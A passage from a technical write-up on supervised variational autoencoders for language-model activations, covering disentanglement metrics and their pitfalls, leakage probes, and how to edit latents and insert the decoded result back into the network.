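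These results don't carry over directly to a dense variational autoencoder, which has no selection step. Suppose that two entries have means of 1.0 and 0.9, each with a noise standard deviation of 0.2. A model that keeps only the larger entry will keep the wrong one in about 36% of draws, and its decoder will then receive zero instead of about 1. A dense decoder receives both entries, each typically off by about 0.2. It can also learn how much noise to expect in each coordinate, and the encoder can reduce the noise where the added precision outweighs the KL penalty. Some evidence suggests that the two approaches can work together. *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* reports a model that generally outperformed both sparse and variational autoencoders of equal capacity, including on language-model activations.

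It's still unclear whether the noise helps with editing. With a standard deviation of 0.2, about 95% of draws fall within 0.4 of the mean, while changing $z_1$ from −2 to +2 moves it by 4, ten times as far. With or without noise, the decoder's behaviour at +2 depends mainly on the French examples it was trained on there. A fair test would train the same supervised model with learned noise and with no noise, using the same initial weights for both and repeating the comparison over several seeds. The version without noise would use the squared penalty in place of the KL term. If the edits work equally well, the autoencoder without noise is the better choice because it's simpler.

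## Measuring how well the factors are separated

A labelled coordinate may predict its label accurately even though other coordinates also carry information about that label, and it may encode other things as well. Several scores measure these two kinds of overlap. Most date from 2017 and 2018, when researchers were training variational autoencoders without labels on synthetic pictures and needed a way to compare the results. These scores require known values of the factors, as Lang, Rahman and Liu (2026) point out in *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation*. In the film example, they can cover language and sentiment, but not topic, which nobody labelled.

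### Gaps between the best two coordinates

The mutual information gap (MIG), from Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders*, uses the mutual information $I(y;z_i)$ between a factor and a coordinate. For each factor, it takes the difference between the most informative coordinate and the runner-up, and divides by the factor's entropy. With $K$ factors,

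$$\text{MIG} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\frac{1}{H(y_j)}\Big(I(y_j;z_{i_j}) - \max_{i\neq i_j} I(y_j;z_i)\Big)$$

where $i_j$ is the coordinate with the most information about factor $j$. If $z_1$ has 0.60 of the 0.693 nats in a balanced language label, and no other coordinate has more than 0.05, the score for language is $(0.60-0.05)/0.693 = 0.79$.

People usually estimate the mutual information by dividing each coordinate into bins and counting, which needs a fair amount of data. With 20 bins and a yes-or-no label, this overestimates the information by about $19/(2N)$ nats for $N$ examples. A coordinate of pure noise would therefore seem to hold about 0.05 nats with 200 examples and about 0.001 nats with 10,000.

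Separated attribute predictability (SAP), which Kumar, Sattigeri and Balakrishnan (2017) proposed in *Variational Inference of Disentangled Latent Concepts from Unlabeled Observations*, replaces mutual information with prediction. If $S_{ij}$ is how well coordinate $i$ alone predicts factor $j$, then

$$\text{SAP} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\Big(S_{i_j j} - \max_{i\neq i_j} S_{ij}\Big)$$

For discrete factors, *Disentangling Learning Representations with Density Estimation* (2023) uses balanced accuracy as $S_{ij}$. A useless coordinate then scores 0.5 on a yes-or-no label, so SAP can't exceed 0.5 even for a perfect latent.

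Both scores measure whether each factor is kept in one coordinate, but not whether that coordinate holds only one factor. Suppose $z_1$ takes the values −3, −1, 1 and 3 for the four kinds of film sentence, and every other coordinate is noise. Then $z_1$ determines both language and sentiment, and the MIG is 1, its maximum.

Gap-based scores are also misleading when a factor has several coordinates by design. For example, if three equally common languages have one coordinate each, and each coordinate perfectly flags its own language, then all three coordinates have the same amount of information about the three-way language label, so the gap is zero. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem for SAP and suggest grouping the coordinates before computing the gap. For a softmax classifier or the characteristic-capturing VAE, it makes sense to treat all of a label's coordinates as a single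 unit.

### The three DCI scores

Eastwood and Williams proposed the disentanglement, completeness and informativeness (DCI) metrics in 2018. One trains a model to predict each factor from the whole latent vector, then records the importance $R_{ij}$ of coordinate $i$ for predicting factor $j$. This could be the absolute weight in a linear model, or the share of the improvement that comes from splits on that coordinate in a decision tree.

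Disentanglement measures whether a coordinate is important for only one factor. For $K$ factors,

$$P_{ij} = \frac{R_{ij}}{\sum_k R_{ik}}, \qquad D_i = 1 + \sum_{j=1}^{K} P_{ij}\log_K P_{ij}$$

and the overall score is an average of the $D_i$, weighted by each coordinate's share of the total importance. Completeness measures whether a factor depends on only one coordinate. For $M$ coordinates,

$$\tilde P_{ij} = \frac{R_{ij}}{\sum_m R_{mj}}, \qquad C_j = 1 + \sum_{i=1}^{M} \tilde P_{ij}\log_M \tilde P_{ij}$$

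Informativeness is just how well the model predicts the factors, so any latent that retains the labels in a usable form does well.

Suppose the importances for the film labels are as follows, where $z_3$ is a free coordinate:

| | Language | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| $z_1$ | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| $z_2$ | 0 | 0.8 |
| $z_3$ | 0.2 | 0 |

The coordinate $z_1$ mixes two factors, so its $D_i$ is only 0.28. The others each have a $D_i$ of 1, and the weighted average is 0.64. Completeness is 0.54 for both labels. Language has leaked into $z_3$, but this lowers only completeness. The coordinate still gets a perfect disentanglement score because language is the only labelled factor it predicts.

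The two names are easy to confuse. In *Structural Equation–VAE*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) swap their definitions when introducing the metrics but define them correctly when giving the results. When a paper reports a single "DCI" number, it is worth checking which of the three it is. The number also depends on the predictor, because one that favours few inputs may give no importance to a redundant copy.

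### The FactorVAE score

The FactorVAE score, from Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, requires batches of examples in which one factor is fixed and the others vary. For the film labels, one batch might contain only French sentences and another only complaints. The procedure is:

1. Remove coordinates that have collapsed to the prior, and divide the rest by their standard deviations over the whole data set.
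2. Encode a batch with one fixed factor and find the coordinate $d$ that varies least within it.
3. Repeat this for many batches, counting in $V_{ij}$ how often coordinate $i$ varied least while factor $j$ was fixed.
4. Assign each coordinate to the factor with its highest count. The score is how often this assignment identifies the fixed factor in $N$ new batches:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\Big(k_n = \arg\max_j V_{d_n j}\Big)$$

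Here $k_n$ is the factor that was fixed in batch $n$, and $d_n$ is the coordinate that varied least.

The FactorVAE score is almost useless for detecting duplicate coordinates. If a free coordinate is an exact copy of $z_1$, either one may vary least in a French batch, but both are assigned to language, so the score stays at 100%. With $K$ factors, random guessing scores $1/K$, so a score of 80% is much less impressive with two factors than with ten. *Measuring Disentanglement* (2020), a review of these metrics, mentions rescaling the score to account for this.

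The same latent can score very differently on different metrics. In *Steering Training Trajectories in Diffusion Representation Learning*, Rasal, Kori and colleagues (2026) trained an image autoencoder without labels on synthetic pictures, using ten random seeds. The average scores were 0.83 for DCI, 0.92 for FactorVAE and 0.22 for MIG. The MIG score would look like failure to a reader who assumed the three metrics were comparable. Each metric also had a standard deviation of about 0.09 to 0.10 across seeds, so a difference of 0.05 between two single runs would tell us very little.

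### The Feature Monosemanticity Score

The Feature Monosemanticity Score (FMS) is newer and was designed for language-model activations. *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity* (Härle, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) introduced it together with G-SAE, a sparse autoencoder trained with labels. FMS uses decision trees, which classify an example by comparing one feature at a time with a threshold.

A tree first learns to predict a concept from all the features. Its first split uses the most informative feature, and the accuracy of that split alone is $a_0$. Removing that feature and training a new tree gives a new first-split accuracy $a_1$. After $p$ removals it is $a_p$. The local score is

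$$\text{FMS}_{local}@p = 2(a_0 - a_p)$$

For a balanced yes-or-no label and $p=1$, this is close to twice the SAP. The global score measures how much other features add to the best one. If $c_i$ is the accuracy after adding $i$ further features, then

$$\text{FMS}_{global} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - a_0)$$

The overall score for one concept is

$$\text{FMS}@p = a_0 \times \frac{\text{FMS}_{local}@p + \text{FMS}_{global}}{2}$$

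and with several concepts one takes the average.

Härle and colleagues give an example from a sparse autoencoder trained on a Llama 3 model. Its best feature has an accuracy of 0.75, with a local score of 0.10 and a global score of 0.79. The combined score is therefore $0.75 \times (0.10+0.79)/2 \approx 0.33$. They report 0.34, presumably because they rounded the inputs. The local score is low because the second-best feature was almost as accurate as the best, at about 0.70.

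The scale is compressed at the bottom. Accuracy can't exceed 1, so the global score can't be lower than $a_0$, and FMS can't be lower than $a_0^2/2$ unless the local score is negative. With $a_0 = 0.75$ the minimum is 0.28, so 0.33 is close to the worst possible result for a feature of that accuracy. The formula also assumes that a useless feature has an accuracy of 0.5, so the concept needs to be present in half of the examples.

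### Why supervision makes the scores easy to raise

These scores are reasonably hard to inflate when the training objective doesn't refer to the factors. They are easier to inflate in a supervised model, because its label loss directly increases the information $z_1$ contains about language, which is the first term in the MIG. It also increases the best accuracy in SAP and FMS.

A large increase in MIG can mean little. Suppose someone trains an ordinary variational autoencoder without labels, then trains a probe to predict language from $h$ and adds the probe's output to the latent as an extra coordinate. The MIG for language may rise from almost zero to 0.79, but the original coordinates are unchanged, so they hold as much information about language as before.

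With the figures from the MIG example, the problem can be large. Suppose $z_1$ has 0.60 nats of information about a balanced language label and each of 50 free coordinates has 0.05 nats. Suppose also, for simplicity, that each coordinate is Gaussian within each language, with the same variance in both, and that the coordinates are independent given the language. A single free coordinate then predicts the language with only 63% accuracy, and $z_1$, the coordinate meant for language, reaches 96%. A probe that combines all 50 free coordinates reaches 99%.

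The scores for language in this latent would be:

| Score | Value |
|---|---|
| MIG | 0.79 |
| SAP | 0.34 (at most 0.5) |
| FMS@1 | About 0.8 |
| DCI completeness, from a tree with one split | 1.00 |
| DCI completeness, from the weights of a logistic regression | 0.03 |
| Accuracy of a probe on all free coordinates | 99% |

MIG, SAP and the local part of FMS compare single coordinates, so a copy spread thinly over many coordinates hardly affects them. The global part of FMS doesn't reveal the copy either, because $z_1$ is already so accurate that other features can't add much. Completeness could reveal it, but only with a predictor that uses all the coordinates. If a user of this model changed $z_1$ to French, the decoder would still receive 50 coordinates that indicate English.

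A smaller problem is that MIG, SAP and FMS all use whichever coordinate scores best, which in a supervised model might be a free coordinate. A simple fix is to measure the gap between the assigned coordinate's score and the best score among the other coordinates. A negative gap would be a clear sign of failure.

### Testing for leakage

The direct way to measure leakage is to freeze the encoder and train a new probe to predict each label from all the free coordinates together. The probe's average loss on held-out examples, in nats, gives a lower bound on the information they hold:

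$$I(y;z_r) \ge H(y) - L_{probe}$$

In the example with 50 free coordinates, the best probe would have a loss of about 0.03, so the free coordinates would hold at least 0.66 of the possible 0.69 nats of information about language. This is only a lower bound. A probe with a loss of 0.69 has found no information about language, but a better probe might still find some.

For this reason one should use both a linear probe and a small neural network. Suppose $z_2$ is ±3 for French sentences and ±1 for English ones, with the sign giving the sentiment. Its average is the same in both languages, so a linear probe would be useless. But the size of $z_2$ determines the language exactly, and a small network would easily learn this. The probes also need enough examples. With 500 free coordinates and 200 labelled sentences, a probe could easily overfit and do badly on held-out data, which might be mistaken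 for good separation.

Two comparisons make the leakage score easier to interpret. Training the same probe on $h$ shows how much label information was available in the first place, and training it on the latent of an untrained, random encoder shows how much survives without any learning. The random baseline can be high. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found that probes on five latents of a random sparse autoencoder had an accuracy of 74% on a set of text-classification tasks, compared with 86% for a trained one. So a high leakage score doesn't necessarily mean that training moved the label into the free coordinates, though the leakage is a problem for editing whatever its cause.

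Leakage can also go the other way, when a labelled coordinate holds more than its label. This is a well-known problem in concept bottleneck models, which predict a set of named concepts from the input and a final answer from the concepts alone. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) attributes leakage to passing on the concepts' predicted probabilities instead of yes-or-no values. A probability of 0.7 rather than 0.9 can carry extra information about the answer. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, show that training the concept dimensions to be uncorrelated doesn't fully prevent leakage. Each dimension can still encode several concepts, and the dimensions can depend on each other. They suggest that even yes-or-no concepts may leak, and argue for explicitly minimising the mutual information between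 dimensions, as Klys and colleagues do between the labels and the free coordinates.

In a supervised variational autoencoder, the size of $z_1$ could likewise hold part of the topic. For labelled factors, probes on $z_1$ alone can detect the extra information. For unlabelled ones, a user could replace every value of $z_1$ with the average for its language, decode, and measure how much the reconstruction error increases. A large increase means that the decoder was using $z_1$ for more than the label. (The test doesn't suit the characteristic-capturing VAE, which puts such details in the labelled coordinates on purpose.)

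### Correlated labels

In *On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data*, Träuble and colleagues (2020) correlated pairs of factors in the training data to study how this affected the learned latents.

Correlation affects the scores as well as the models. Suppose that language and sentiment are both balanced but agree 90% of the time, so that most French sentences are praise and most English ones are complaints. Knowing one label then gives

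$$0.693 - 0.325 = 0.368 \text{ nats}$$

about the other, where 0.325 is the entropy of a 90/10 split. Now take a perfect latent in which $z_1$ is exactly the language and $z_2$ exactly the sentiment. The runner-up for language is $z_2$, with 0.368 nats. The MIG is therefore $(0.693-0.368)/0.693 = 0.47$, although the separation could not be better.

A worse latent can even get a higher score. Let $z_1$ be the language again, but let $z_2$ record only whether the two labels agree. Because agreement is equally common in both languages, $z_2$ has no information about language on its own, and language gets a gap of 1. It has no information about sentiment on its own either. But $z_1$ has 0.368 nats about sentiment, which gives a gap of 0.53. The average is 0.77, well above the 0.47 of the perfect latent. Computing the MIG on a balanced test set, with equal numbers of all four combinations, puts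 the two in the right order:

| Latent | MIG when labels agree 90% of the time | MIG on a balanced test set |
|---|---|---|
| $z_1$ = language, $z_2$ = sentiment | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| $z_1$ = language, $z_2$ = whether the labels agree | 0.77 | 0.50 |

On correlated data, the standard normal prior has the same bias as the MIG, because it favours independent coordinates and the coordinates of the perfect latent are strongly correlated. Direct supervision would prevent this extreme case, because $z_2$ would predict sentiment no better than chance. But I expect milder mixtures to remain when the label loss has a small weight.

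A balanced test set drawn from 1,000 sentences whose labels agree 90% of the time can contain only about 200 sentences. At that size the bias from binning is no longer negligible, and balanced accuracy is a safer measure.

The same correction applies to leakage tests. A probe that predicts language from $z_2$ would have an accuracy of 90% even on the perfect latent. Testing the probe separately on positive and negative sentences removes the effect of the correlation. The relevant quantity is the conditional mutual information $I(\text{language}; z_2\,|\,\text{sentiment})$, which is zero for the perfect latent and 0.325 nats for the latent that records agreement. The latter value is all the uncertainty about language that remains once sentiment is known.

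When topic predicts language, as in the collection of French wine and English football sentences, a probe can infer the language from the topic information that the free coordinates are supposed to hold. Without topic labels, there is no way to tell whether the probe is doing this or reading a direct copy of the language.

### Scores that remove latents

All the scores above depend only on the encoder, so scrambling the decoder wouldn't change them. Chanin did this to a sparse autoencoder by shuffling which decoder direction belonged to which latent. Probes on five latents were still 86% accurate, although the decoder was now useless.

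Spurious correlation removal (SCR) and targeted probe perturbation (TPP) are meant to be better measures. Both set latents to zero and measure the effect on a probe. They are part of *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a widely used set of tests for sparse autoencoders. In Chanin's experiment, scrambling the decoder reduced both scores to about zero, as it should.

For SCR, one deliberately trains a biased probe. With the film sentences, it could learn sentiment from French praise and English complaints only, so that it can rely on language instead of sentiment. One then finds the $N$ latents whose averages differ most between French and English, sets them to zero, and tests the probe on balanced data. The score is the share of the lost accuracy that this recovers:

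$$\text{SCR} = \frac{A_{ablated} - A_{biased}}{A_{clean} - A_{biased}}$$

where $A_{clean}$ is the accuracy of a probe trained on data without the bias. If the biased probe has an accuracy of 70%, the clean one 95%, and the biased one rises to 80% after the removal, SCR is 0.4. If the bias had cost only one percentage point, a change of half a point would move the score by 0.5.

TPP uses one probe for each class in a group, such as French, English and Spanish. One sets to zero the $N$ latents whose removal does the most damage to the French probe, then compares the damage:

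$$\text{TPP} = \Delta A_{French} - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\Delta A_{English} + \Delta A_{Spanish}\big)$$

where $\Delta A$ is the loss of accuracy. A drop of 35 points for French and 5 for each of the others gives 0.30.

Baker and Li applied both scores to one ordinary sparse autoencoder and one variational version, with its sampling turned off. The variational model had only 1,474 live features, and selective removal is easier with fewer features, so they compared it with the 1,474 most-used features of the ordinary model. The two scores gave opposite answers:

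| Score | Variational | Ordinary, reduced to the same size | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCR | 0.102 | 0.020 | +0.082 |
| TPP | 0.106 | 0.191 | −0.085 |

Noise in the test set doesn't explain the disagreement. When Baker and Li resampled the test set, the 95% interval was 0.024 to 0.150 for the SCR difference and −0.090 to −0.081 for the TPP difference. SCR and TPP selected features with similar usage, contrary to their suspicion that SCR was selecting rarely used features and TPP frequently used ones. The variational model also scored better on SCR in 7 of 8 comparisons on other data. Baker and Li stress that this is only one pair of models, which also differed in whether training revived dead features. Still, someone who had computed only one of the scores could have confidently reported that either model was better, depending on the score.

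Chanin's audit suggests that neither answer is very reliable. It tested six SAEBench scores, and SCR and TPP did worst. The audit scored four sparse autoencoders repeatedly during training. TPP with 50 or more latents removed fell over time in all four, and SCR with the standard 10 latents fell in two. If those scores were accurate, training was making the autoencoders worse. TPP at 10 latents was also very noisy. Scoring the same autoencoder five times with different random seeds gave an average of 0.025 and a standard deviation of 0.010.

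The audit also used *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), which generates artificial activations from 16,384 known feature directions. With the right answer available, Chanin could check whether autoencoders that recovered the true directions better also scored better. These are the rank correlations, where 1 is ideal:

| Latents removed | 10 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCR | +0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |
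| TPP | −0.03 | +0.46 | +0.60 |
| TPP on features too rare for the autoencoder to learn | +0.42 | +0.75 | +0.71 |

The last row is a control whose correlations should be near zero, but they are higher than those for features the autoencoders could learn. SCR is unreliable even at 10 latents, where its correlation looks acceptable. It ranked a perfect autoencoder, built from the true features, below 11 of the 35 trained ones, and its correlation ranged from −0.10 to +0.90 across reasonable variations of the artificial data. Chanin recommends avoiding both scores.

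The audit's training comparison used only one language model, and real activations may differ from the artificial ones in important ways. Some of the failures might not carry over to a supervised variational autoencoder, which assigns one coordinate to each label and so doesn't need to choose the top $N$. But setting a coordinate to zero also means something different there. In a sparse autoencoder, zero means that a feature is absent, whereas in the film example $z_1 = 0$ is halfway between French and English. I would leave both scores out until someone has validated them for this kind of model.

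### A minimum set of scores

A paper on a supervised variational autoencoder should report at least the following, for each label and on held-out data:

1. The balanced accuracy of the labelled coordinate, next to that of a linear probe on $h$.
2. The balanced accuracy and held-out loss of a linear probe and a small neural network trained on all the free coordinates together, next to the same probes on $h$ and on a random encoder's latent.
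3. The balanced accuracy of each labelled coordinate at predicting every other label, measured separately for each value of its own label.
4. The MIG on a balanced test set, using the assigned coordinate or block for each label, so that readers can compare the model with earlier work.
5. The reconstruction error and the number of free coordinates that haven't collapsed. A model whose free coordinates have all collapsed has no leakage, but only because they hold no information at all.

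Each reported score should be an average over several training runs, with its standard deviation. Chanin compared four similar sparse autoencoders using three training seeds for each, and on many of the measures a different autoencoder scored best with each seed.

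## Editing a latent and returning it to the network

An edited latent has no effect on a language model until a decoder turns it back into an activation. Bronzini, Nicolini and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperdimensional Probe*, map activations to a code built from named concepts, and they acknowledge that this one-way mapping rules out causal tests. To steer a model they had to design a two-way version. A supervised variational autoencoder already has a decoder, written $D$ here, so an edit takes five steps:

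1. Run the language model up to the chosen layer and record the activation $h$.
2. Centre and scale $h$, encode it, and use the mean $\mu$ as the latent $z$. A random draw would make the same edit give different results each time.
3. Change one labelled coordinate, for example $z_1$ from −2 to +2, to get $z'$.
4. Decode $z'$ and return the output to the original scale.
5. Insert the result into the network in place of $h$ and let the later layers run as usual.

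When the model writes a reply, every new token passes through the same layer, so the user also has to decide whether to edit those activations. If the user edits only the prompt's activations, the model may switch back to English after a few words. Editing every token avoids this, but requires an autoencoder trained on activations from all those positions.

### Replacement and difference injection

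Step 5 can insert $D(z')$ itself, which is replacement. It can also add the change that the edit made to the decoder's output, which is difference injection:

$$h + D(z') - D(z)$$

Suppose an activation has two entries, $h = (3, 1)$. The autoencoder reconstructs it as $D(z) = (2.6, 1.3)$, and editing the latent changes the reconstruction to $D(z') = (1.6, 2.3)$.

| Method | Calculation | Inserted activation |
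|---|---|---|
| Replacement | $D(z')$ | (1.6, 2.3) |
| Difference injection | $(3, 1) + (1.6, 2.3) - (2.6, 1.3)$ | (2.0, 2.0) |

The two results differ by $(0.4, -0.3)$, which is the reconstruction error $h - D(z)$. Replacement discards this error, and difference injection keeps it. *What is the functional role of SAE errors*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes the same decomposition for sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Researchers write an activation as a sum of features plus an error term, and they keep the error as a separate node when they trace the model's computation.

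The reconstruction error can be nearly as large as the edit. For example, if scaled activations have 4,096 entries and a total variance of 4,096, and the difference between French and English accounts for 5% of that variance, the French and English averages are about 29 units apart. An autoencoder that explains 90% of the variance leaves an error with a typical length of about 20. If the decoder's output replaces the original activations, the later layers receive both the edit and the error, and we can't tell from the behaviour alone which of them mattered.

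With difference injection, an edit of size zero leaves the network unchanged, so any change in behaviour comes from the edit. But the leftover part of $h$, $h - D(z)$, still describes the original sentence. If the autoencoder did not capture some of the evidence that the sentence is English, difference injection adds that evidence back. A probe trained to predict the language from $h - D(z)$ would show how serious this problem is. If the probe does no better than chance, difference injection is the better default.

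*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) uses both kinds of intervention with sparse autoencoders. To steer, it adds an average of several decoder directions to the activation, which preserves the part of the activation that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. To test whether refusal depends on certain latents, it sets them to zero, decodes, and replaces the activation with the result. The effects of this second procedure need to be compared with a run that replaces the activation with its unedited reconstruction.

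### Damage from reconstruction alone

That comparison run inserts $D(z)$, with no edit, at the same tokens that the edit will use. The usual measure is how much worse the language model then predicts the next token. Researchers often report it as the fraction of loss recovered,

$$\frac{L_{ablated} - L_{reconstructed}}{L_{ablated} - L_{original}}$$

where $L$ is the average prediction loss and $L_{ablated}$ is the loss after removing the activation altogether. A perfect reconstruction scores 1.

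The score depends on how the activation is removed. Suppose the original loss is 2.0 nats and the reconstruction raises it to 2.2. If setting the activation to zero raises the loss to 12, the fraction recovered is 98%. If replacing it with the average activation raises the loss to 6, the fraction is 95%. The reconstruction raises the loss by 0.2 nats in both cases, so it makes sense to report that increase as well.

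In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) replaced activations in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with a public sparse autoencoder's reconstructions of them. They did this for every token except special tokens in 2,048 text sequences. The loss rose by 0.198, a large increase given that the reconstructions are meant to match the original activations. If the loss is in nats, perplexity (the exponential of the loss) rose by about 22%.

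The average loss can hide changes in behaviour, because a bad reconstruction sometimes makes the correct next token more likely by accident. Comparing the whole output distribution avoids this:

$$D_{KL}\big(p_{original}\,\|\,p_{reconstructed}\big)$$

If the model originally gives two possible next words probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and the reconstruction changes them to 0.5 each, the divergence is 0.08 nats whichever word comes next. The loss would rise by 0.34 nats if the next word were the first and fall by 0.51 if it were the second.

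Variance explained is a poor substitute for either measure, since the later layers may rely on directions with little variance. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026), an informal research log, describes sparse autoencoders whose explained variance improved with scale while they preserved the model's behaviour less well. The log is weak evidence, but the test it recommends, measuring prediction loss after inserting the reconstruction, takes little compute.

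Reconstruction can also harm abilities that next-token loss barely reflects. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) therefore compares the original model's benchmark scores with its scores when unsteered reconstructions replace its activations. Someone using replacement should do the same, then measure each edit's effect against the reconstructed model instead of the original.

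### Why the same edit can have different effects

A sparse autoencoder usually has a linear decoder. In Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), *Scaling Monosemanticity*, which applied sparse autoencoders to the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, the reconstruction is a constant plus a weighted sum of fixed directions, one for each feature. With such a decoder, changing one coordinate gives

$$D(z') - D(z) = (z_1' - z_1)\,w_1$$

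where $w_1$ is that coordinate's direction. The input affects only how far the activation moves, and a user who always raises $z_1$ by 4 adds exactly the same vector every time. Difference injection is then ordinary steering with a fixed vector.

The decoder of a variational autoencoder is normally a nonlinear network, and the effect of changing $z_1$ can depend on every other coordinate. Consider a toy decoder with two outputs, $D(z) = (z_1,\ z_1 z_2)$, and switch the language of two of the film sentences:

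| Sentence | $z$ | $D(z)$ | $D(z')$ with $z_1 = 2$ | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The film was wonderful | (−2, 2) | (−2, −4) | (2, 4) | (4, 8) |
| The film was dreadful | (−2, −2) | (−2, 4) | (2, −4) | (4, −8) |

The same edit moves the second entry in opposite directions in the two rows. This could be useful if the language model represents French praise and French complaint differently, because no single vector could make both changes. It also means that a successful edit on one sentence is weak evidence that the edit will work on another, so the test set has to cover many combinations of the other factors.

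One can easily check whether a trained decoder uses this freedom by computing $D(z') - D(z)$ for a few hundred inputs and taking the cosine similarity between pairs of these changes. In the toy example, the similarity is −0.6. If it is close to 1 for all pairs, the decoder is effectively linear for this edit, and a fixed steering vector would probably work just as well.

### How far to move a coordinate

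Shu and colleagues trained with a standard normal prior on their labelled coordinates, and at the edit strength they found best, they set those coordinates to 5 or −5. A standard normal variable exceeds 5 about once in 3.5 million draws. If a labelled coordinate followed its prior, a training set of a million activations would probably contain no value above 5, and the decoder's output there would be extrapolation.

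Labelled coordinates don't follow the prior exactly, because the label loss pushes them outward. The safest way to choose a value for an edit is to encode the training set and look at which values occur. For an edit towards French, a value beyond the 95th percentile for French sentences is an extrapolation and needs separate tests.

The decoder's behavior outside the range depends on its architecture. A network built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, eventually becomes linear along any straight line, so its output keeps growing as the coordinate does. With saturating units such as tanh in the last hidden layer, the output levels off, and increasing the edit from 5 to 10 may barely change it.

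Large edits are common with sparse autoencoders. Templeton and colleagues set a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge to ten times its highest observed value, and the model began to describe itself as the bridge. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) also measures edits in multiples of the highest observed value. One feature related to refusal affected the output at 1 times that value, and another worked best at 5 times.

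These results don't justify equally large edits in a variational autoencoder. With a linear decoder, setting a latent to ten times its maximum makes the edit larger without changing its direction, but a nonlinear decoder can also change the direction once the latent is outside its training range. In both cases, the later layers receive an activation that ordinary text may never produce. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* found that larger values made the model refuse more unsafe prompts, but also more safe ones, and lowered its benchmark scores.

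### Activations that ordinary text never produces

An edited activation can fall outside the range of natural activations even when each of its coordinates has an ordinary value. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove this geometrically in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose all natural activations lie in a disc of radius 2 centred on the origin. Taking the first coordinate from $(2, 0)$ and the second from $(0, 2)$ gives $(2, 2)$, which lies outside the disc, about 2.8 from the origin. They show that such a combination exists for most shapes, except boxes aligned with the axes.

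If the coordinates of the encoded latents were independent, copying one coordinate from another randomly chosen example would give a latent from the same distribution. This is an argument for editing in a latent space with independent coordinates. The guarantee fails when factors are correlated. For example, if nearly all the French sentences in the training data are praise, a French complaint is an unfamiliar combination even if each of its coordinates has a moderate value.

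Grant and colleagues also tested three common methods: adding a difference of averages, inserting sparse autoencoder reconstructions, and swapping learned subspaces between examples. All three produced activations further from the natural distribution than natural samples were from each other. This isn't always harmful. If the next layer multiplies the activation by a matrix $W$, adding a vector $v$ with $Wv = 0$ doesn't change the result.

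They construct a small circuit to show how an edit can mislead. The circuit has three ReLU units and assigns an activation to class A if any of them is active. For natural class-A activations, only units 1 and 2 are active. Adding the average difference between the classes to one class-B activation makes the circuit assign it to class A, as intended, but only because unit 3 becomes active. A researcher who saw only the output would conclude that the edit had worked through the normal mechanism.

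To remedy this, they project the edited activation onto the set of weighted averages of natural class-A activations. This makes unit 3 inactive, and the circuit no longer answers A. They take this to confirm that the effect came from leaving the natural distribution. But in this example the projected point is the midpoint of the two natural class-A activations, and the circuit doesn't assign that midpoint to class A. An average of natural activations can itself be unnatural, which matters for anyone who edits activations toward class averages.

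The damage may also appear only in some contexts. In an extension of the same circuit, the edited activation gives the intended answer until another input adds a moderate signal, which switches the answer to a third class. The same signal would not have this effect on a natural activation. Similarly, an edit that produces good French after a short film review could fail in a long conversation.

A basic check is whether edited activations stay within the range of natural variation. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that its interventions on the language model Gemma 3 kept the cosine similarity with the original activation above 0.99 and changed the activation's length by a factor between 0.91 and 1.10. Natural activations at the same positions had pairwise similarities mostly between 0.997 and 1.000, and length ratios between 0.90 and 1.11. The similarity threshold is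 slightly too loose, since an edited activation at 0.992 would pass but fall below the natural range. Similarities this close to 1 also suggest that a large shared component dominates the activations, so subtracting the mean first would make the check more sensitive.

Training can also reduce the problem. Grant and colleagues add a loss that pulls each edited activation towards the average of natural activations with the intended values. On a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small weight on this loss brought edited activations closer to natural ones without making the interventions less accurate. In a supervised variational autoencoder, one could switch $z_1$ during training, decode, and penalize the distance between the result and the average activation for French sentences of the same sentiment. Too large a weight on this penalty would erase the topic and other details, because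 the average contains none of them. Grant and colleagues caution that keeping edited activations closer to natural ones lowers the risk of activating unusual pathways but doesn't eliminate it.

### Correcting edits with a generative model of activations

Luo and colleagues use a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, to repair activations after the edit. They call it a meta-model because it models another model's internal states. They trained it to produce realistic activations, using one billion residual-stream activations collected from the middle layer of a Llama model as it processed web text.

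In training, each standardised activation $h$ is mixed with Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ in a random proportion $t$ between 0 and 1:

$$h_t = (1-t)\,h + t\,\epsilon$$

The network receives $h_t$ and $t$ and learns to predict $\epsilon - h$, the direction from the activation to the noise. Following the predictions backwards in small steps turns pure noise into a new activation. The network handles one token at a time, so it is a stack of feed-forward layers without attention. It uses no labels.

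To check its quality, Luo and colleagues generated 50,000 activations and compared them with real ones using the Fréchet distance, which measures differences in the mean and covariance. Lower is better, and the first row shows the distance between two sets of real activations:

| Activations | Llama, 1 billion parameters | Llama, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.22 | 2.60 |
| Largest meta-model | 0.53 | 5.93 |
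| Sparse autoencoder reconstructions | 1.99 | 6.91 |

The meta-model is close to the real distribution for the smaller model. For the larger model, it does modestly better than the sparse autoencoder, although the autoencoder has an easier task because it starts from real activations instead of noise.

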